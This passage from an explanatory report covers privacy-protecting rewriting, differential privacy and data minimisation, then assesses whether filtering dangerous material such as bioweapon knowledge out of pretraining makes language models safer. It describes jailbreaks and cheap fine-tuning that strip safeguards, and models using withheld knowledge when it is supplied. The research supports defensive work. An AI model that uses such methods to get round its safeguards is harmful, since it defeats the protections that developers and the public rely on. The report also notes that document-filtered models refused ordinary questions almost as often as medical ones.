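| Guessing and rewriting (Staab and colleagues) | 37% | 0.79 |
| IntentAnony | 35% | 0.92 |

On a second set of posts, the older guess-and-rewrite method protected people better than IntentAnony (33% versus 41%) but made the posts less useful. The usefulness score also favors light editing, because text that barely changes keeps most of its words.

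The averages combine very different results for different attributes. IntentAnony cut correct guesses about location from 59% to 10%, but it cut those about gender only from 89% to 73%, and those about income stayed at about 74%. A rewriter can delete a town's name, but, as Yan and colleagues also point out, it is harder to prevent a correct guess about an attribute with only a few possible values. Some of the remaining correct guesses may come from luck or common assumptions rather than from clues left in the text.

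Rewriting gives authors partial protection too. When Desai and colleagues had a model disguise the style of peer reviews contributed by six researchers, the share that Claude Opus 5.5 could attribute fell from about 41% to 15%. But rewriting leaves the subject and ideas in place, and for 34 stories by writers very familiar to Claude, it named 32 of the authors before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards.

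Yan and colleagues instead tried adding text that makes an attacker's model refuse to answer. This method requires access to the model's internals and wouldn't stop a person from reading the clues.

### Why differential privacy doesn't stop inference

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical guarantee about what the result of an analysis can reveal about any one person in the data. It requires that, for every possible result,

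probability with a person's data ≤ e^ε × probability without it

and the same the other way round. The number ε sets how strict the guarantee is. If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.105, so including someone's data can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. Analysts usually achieve this by limiting each person's influence on the result and adding random noise.

The standard example of what the guarantee does not cover is a study of smoking and cancer. Suppose 150 of 1,000 smokers and 10 of 1,000 non-smokers in the study develop lung cancer. An insurer that knows a certain man smokes reads the study, now estimates his risk at 15%, and raises his premium. If he was one of the 1,000 smokers, removing his record would change that figure by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the insurer would have reached the same conclusion if he had never taken part.

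If a man who smokes took part in a study of smoking and cancer, differential privacy would hide whether he was in the study and what his record said. It isn't meant to hide the link between smoking and cancer, which is the reason for doing the study. To keep an insurer from using that link against him, he would have to conceal that he smokes.

A language model trained with differential privacy would be much less likely to repeat a sentence from one person's medical records. But it would still learn from many people's writing that someone who counts carbohydrates and keeps medication in a fridge may have diabetes, and it could draw the same inference from a stranger's message. Yan and colleagues therefore say differential privacy has limited effect against inference.

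Recognising an author is a partial exception, because it relies on what the model learned from that person's own writing. A guarantee covering everything one person has written should in principle make them harder to recognise, but one that covers each document separately would give little protection to someone with hundreds of posts in the training data.

### What to leave out and what to say

*Data minimisation* means collecting and sharing only what a task needs. It limits what a provider can leak, what a court can demand and what an assistant can reveal indirectly. It also leaves fewer clues for anyone to combine later. However, it can't take back what someone has already published or stop their relatives from posting.

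Who receives the information also matters. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their own chat histories. The users were generally more curious than distressed, though most found at least one inference uncomfortable. They were much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using the inferences than with the chatbot's provider using them. The researchers also distinguish a system's *memory*, the facts it has stored, from its inferences. Deleting the stored fact "asked for help with a sick-leave email" doesn't stop the system from drawing the same conclusion from the next such email.

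Withholding a personal detail does harm when the task depends on it. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to take ibuprofen should mention being pregnant or having kidney disease, because either can make the drug dangerous. If they don't, the model will probably give advice that suits most adults. This is the same problem as with a clinical formula that omits a relevant trait, except that here the patient chose what to leave out.

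The patient can usually withhold their identity instead. Advice about ibuprofen doesn't depend on the patient's name, employer or hospital, and an age in years is as useful as a date of birth. Hospitals do something similar when they replace the names in medical reports before sharing them. In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier (2026) reports that this has become "very safe" when many detection programs check the same text, but then qualifies that conclusion. An unusual medical history can still identify someone who already appears in a news story or a patient forum, so the protection is weakest for people with rare conditions.

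Some requests reveal a personal detail however they are worded. A guest who needs a kosher meal at a company dinner has to ask for one, and the organiser will probably infer that the guest is Jewish. Huang and colleagues left such cases out of their leakage scores because the task required the detail. If adding a helpful extra request to a message might reveal something personal, they suggest that the assistant explain the risk and get the user's approval before sending it.

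## Does keeping dangerous knowledge out of training make a model safer?

Some developers remove text about subjects such as biological weapons before training a language model, so that it never learns them. The evidence suggests this makes a model moderately safer, mainly because putting the knowledge back takes more work. Removing the text doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies. It is less clear how much a model could work out from the remaining text.

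The usual alternative is to let the model learn the subject and then train it to refuse dangerous questions. Such a model can still tell a nurse how to treat an infection. But the dangerous knowledge stays in its *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts, and users sometimes reach it with a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around the refusals. Anyone can also download an open-weight model and *fine-tune* it, or train it further on texts of their choice. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer consistently undo safeguards added after training. The developer can't recall copies already downloaded.

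### The Deep Ignorance experiments

O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text, removing a different amount of biology from each model's training data. They wanted to keep the models from learning facts that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves, and they measured how much of this knowledge the models had with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test.

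Their filter first flagged the roughly 8% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The strict version deleted them all. In the last tenth or so of training, a gentler version passed them to a small model that classified each one in context, so that advice about covering a cough could stay even if it mentioned pathogens. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

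The research group EleutherAI published the scores with the models, on a page called *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*. Random guessing would score 25% on both versions of the hazard test.

| Model | Hazard test, all answers shown | Hazard test, each answer rated separately | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Gentler filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
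| Unfiltered, then circuit breaking and latent adversarial training | 27.4% | 24.4% | 56.4% |

Filtering reduced the models' scores to about chance when they couldn't compare the answers, but removed only about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance when they could. Some of the remaining advantage was probably skill at multiple-choice tests. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original version of the test, and the researchers had dropped only the questions that three other models could answer without reading them.

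The unfiltered model didn't know much either. The researchers stopped training once it reached 50% on the original test, so the experiment doesn't show how well filtering would work on a model with expert knowledge.

*Circuit breaking* scrambles a finished model's internal calculations when a forbidden subject comes up. *Latent adversarial training* disturbs those calculations to draw out the unwanted knowledge, and trains the model to suppress it anyway. Together they did at least as well as filtering on these tests but were much easier to undo. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly made them ineffective, so a company could remove the safeguards by accident while adapting the model to its own work. The same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models' hazard scores. When the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on the withheld biology, the filtering withstood up to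 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as safeguards added after training.

### The price of putting it back

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a run of ten thousand steps costs only about $50 in computing power for someone who already has suitable texts. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think the texts are the bigger obstacle, because the research dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble.

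That defence fails where the withheld data is public. Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn patterns in the building blocks of proteins as other models learn patterns in text. Withholding data on viruses made the larger models clearly worse at predictions about viruses and hardly affected their other predictions. Further training on the withheld data restored the lost performance for less than $80. The tests measured prediction, and nobody yet has a good way to estimate the risk of harm from such scores.

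Other researchers have tried to make filtering harder to reverse. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual tokens because deleting whole documents throws away useful text and can miss a medical sentence on a page about something else. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

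They also compared filtering with *unlearning*, which trains a finished model to remove its knowledge of a subject. Restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering over the safeguards they compared it with, so the size of the benefit seems to depend heavily on the subject, the model and the method filtering is compared with.

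In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with repeated adjustments during training that made the model worse at the unwanted subject. A model with a billion parameters then needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the $50 attack, the attack would cost $1,000, which would deter a casual user but not a well-funded group.

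### What developers have reported

Anthropic tested filtering on its own models. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's score on a hazard test fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on general tests. They describe this as a 33% reduction because they measure from the 25% that guessing would score:

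(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 33%

In absolute terms, the filtered model got about three more questions wrong in every 100.

Chen and colleagues also found that a filter can perform better in testing than in use. A large model following written instructions was the most accurate classifier they tried on test documents. But when they used it to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the hazard test than one trained without any filter. They suspect that the test documents, which language models had written, were too unlike real web pages.

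Outsiders know little about how well filtering works in the most capable commercial models. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers said they filtered harmful text, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how they evaluated the results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data, and leaves tailored filters for individual harms to future work.

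This lack of detail matters because the same methods can hide other subjects. According to *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026), simple keyword filters can remove particular facts or historical events from a model's training data. Someone who filters a public dataset could also affect other developers' models without those developers knowing.

### Giving the model the missing documents

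A model trained without dangerous information can still use it when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The models trained on filtered data did well. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no tested combination of safeguards held up when the models were fine-tuned and then given the abstracts.

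O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find a document with a search tool, a person can usually find and read it too, so the model may add little. This argument is convincing when the document states the answer, as it did in their test, but less so for a difficult subject, where a capable model could also explain the document, combine it with others and correct the reader's mistakes.

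A company that runs its model on its own servers could train it without the dangerous material and let only approved researchers connect it to a database containing that material. The developer of an open-weight model has no control over what users supply to it.

### Working out what was left out

A model might also infer withheld knowledge from permitted text. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model on distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, without writing out any reasoning or seeing worked examples in its prompt. In other tests, models trained only on coin flip results could determine whether the coin was biased, and those trained only on a function's inputs and outputs could define the function.

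This resembles recovering someone's sex from a loan application. Distances to three cities that aren't in a line fix a point on a map, so the remaining data fully determined the answer. The model had also already learned about Paris and only had to connect the unnamed city to it. But permitted text about a dangerous technology may not determine the missing part, for instance if people discovered it only by experiment.

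The protein experiments tested inference in a more realistic setting, with mixed results. When Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered model further on permitted data alone, it closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model on one set of virus-related tests and 33% on another. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the gap between them on the first set narrowed only from about 0.12 to 0.09, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. When the researchers withheld only some groups of viruses, the models mostly lost ability on those groups, and what they had learned about the others didn't make up for the loss.

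Models sometimes learn a subject from scraps of text that the filter missed, which can make it look as if they inferred it. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents.

### Why filtering toxic text can backfire

Removing insults and hate speech from training data to make a model more polite may also make it worse at recognising such text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained billion-parameter models on the same clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. Models trained on more 4chan text were better at detecting toxicity.

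The researchers then tried to make the models less toxic. The table shows the average toxicity of the models' answers to one set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Correction | Clean text only | With 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instructions to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

*Steering* pushes a model's internal calculations away from a direction associated with toxicity, much as Karvonen and Marks neutralised race and gender. The model trained on toxic text was more toxic than the one trained without it before any correction, but less toxic after every kind of correction in the table. One explanation is that it had a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which steering could change without disturbing much else. Steering worked less well when more than 10% of the training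 text was toxic.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for biology than for toxicity because specialist knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, whereas toxicity is a tendency that a model can show using everyday words no filter would remove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that filtering seems to work better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

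Some ways of filtering out knowledge can also make a model harder to control. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. After token filtering, the model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it still answered ordinary ones. After document filtering, it refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

The researchers think the token-filtered model only had to detect that medical text was unfamiliar. That wouldn't help it make finer distinctions, and the filtered models did have trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who wanted a model to discuss one subject and refuse the other might therefore do better to train it on both. Without refusal training, missing knowledge could itself be harmful, because some filtered models gave fluent but false medical answers.

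### Is a procedure harder to recover than a trait?

Guessing someone's sex means choosing between a few possible answers, and even a poor guess can skew decisions across thousands of loans. A long technical procedure has far more possible versions, and one wrong step may ruin it, for example if the model has to work out each of 20 steps independently and nobody can check the result along the way.

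| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Training also rewards a language model less for reconstructing a missing procedure than it rewards a credit model for inferring applicants' sex. Inferring sex reduces the credit model's errors if sex helps predict default. Reconstructing a procedure reduces the language model's errors only if it helps predict the permitted text, and it usually won't help much. The underlying science does help, so the model will learn the science.

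The table also shows how growing capability could erode this protection. A model that improves from 80% to 95% on each step may still look unreliable, but its chance of getting the whole procedure right has risen about thirtyfold. That chance would rise further if the model could test each step and correct its mistakes.

The experiments so far seem to suggest the opposite, since Rathi and Radford found that filtering had a larger effect on larger models, as did Maiwald and colleagues. But they measured the gap between filtered and unfiltered models, and a filtered model can become more capable with size even as that gap widens. From the smallest protein model to the largest, filtered models improved at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses, though only about a third as much as unfiltered ones. These models were also far smaller than today's leading systems, which can reason at length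 and search the web.

Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents a filter misses or from a handful of search results. They expect filtering to remain useful even then. A model that has to work out a dangerous subject from scratch will probably need to write out much more of its reasoning, which gives monitoring software more chances to catch it.
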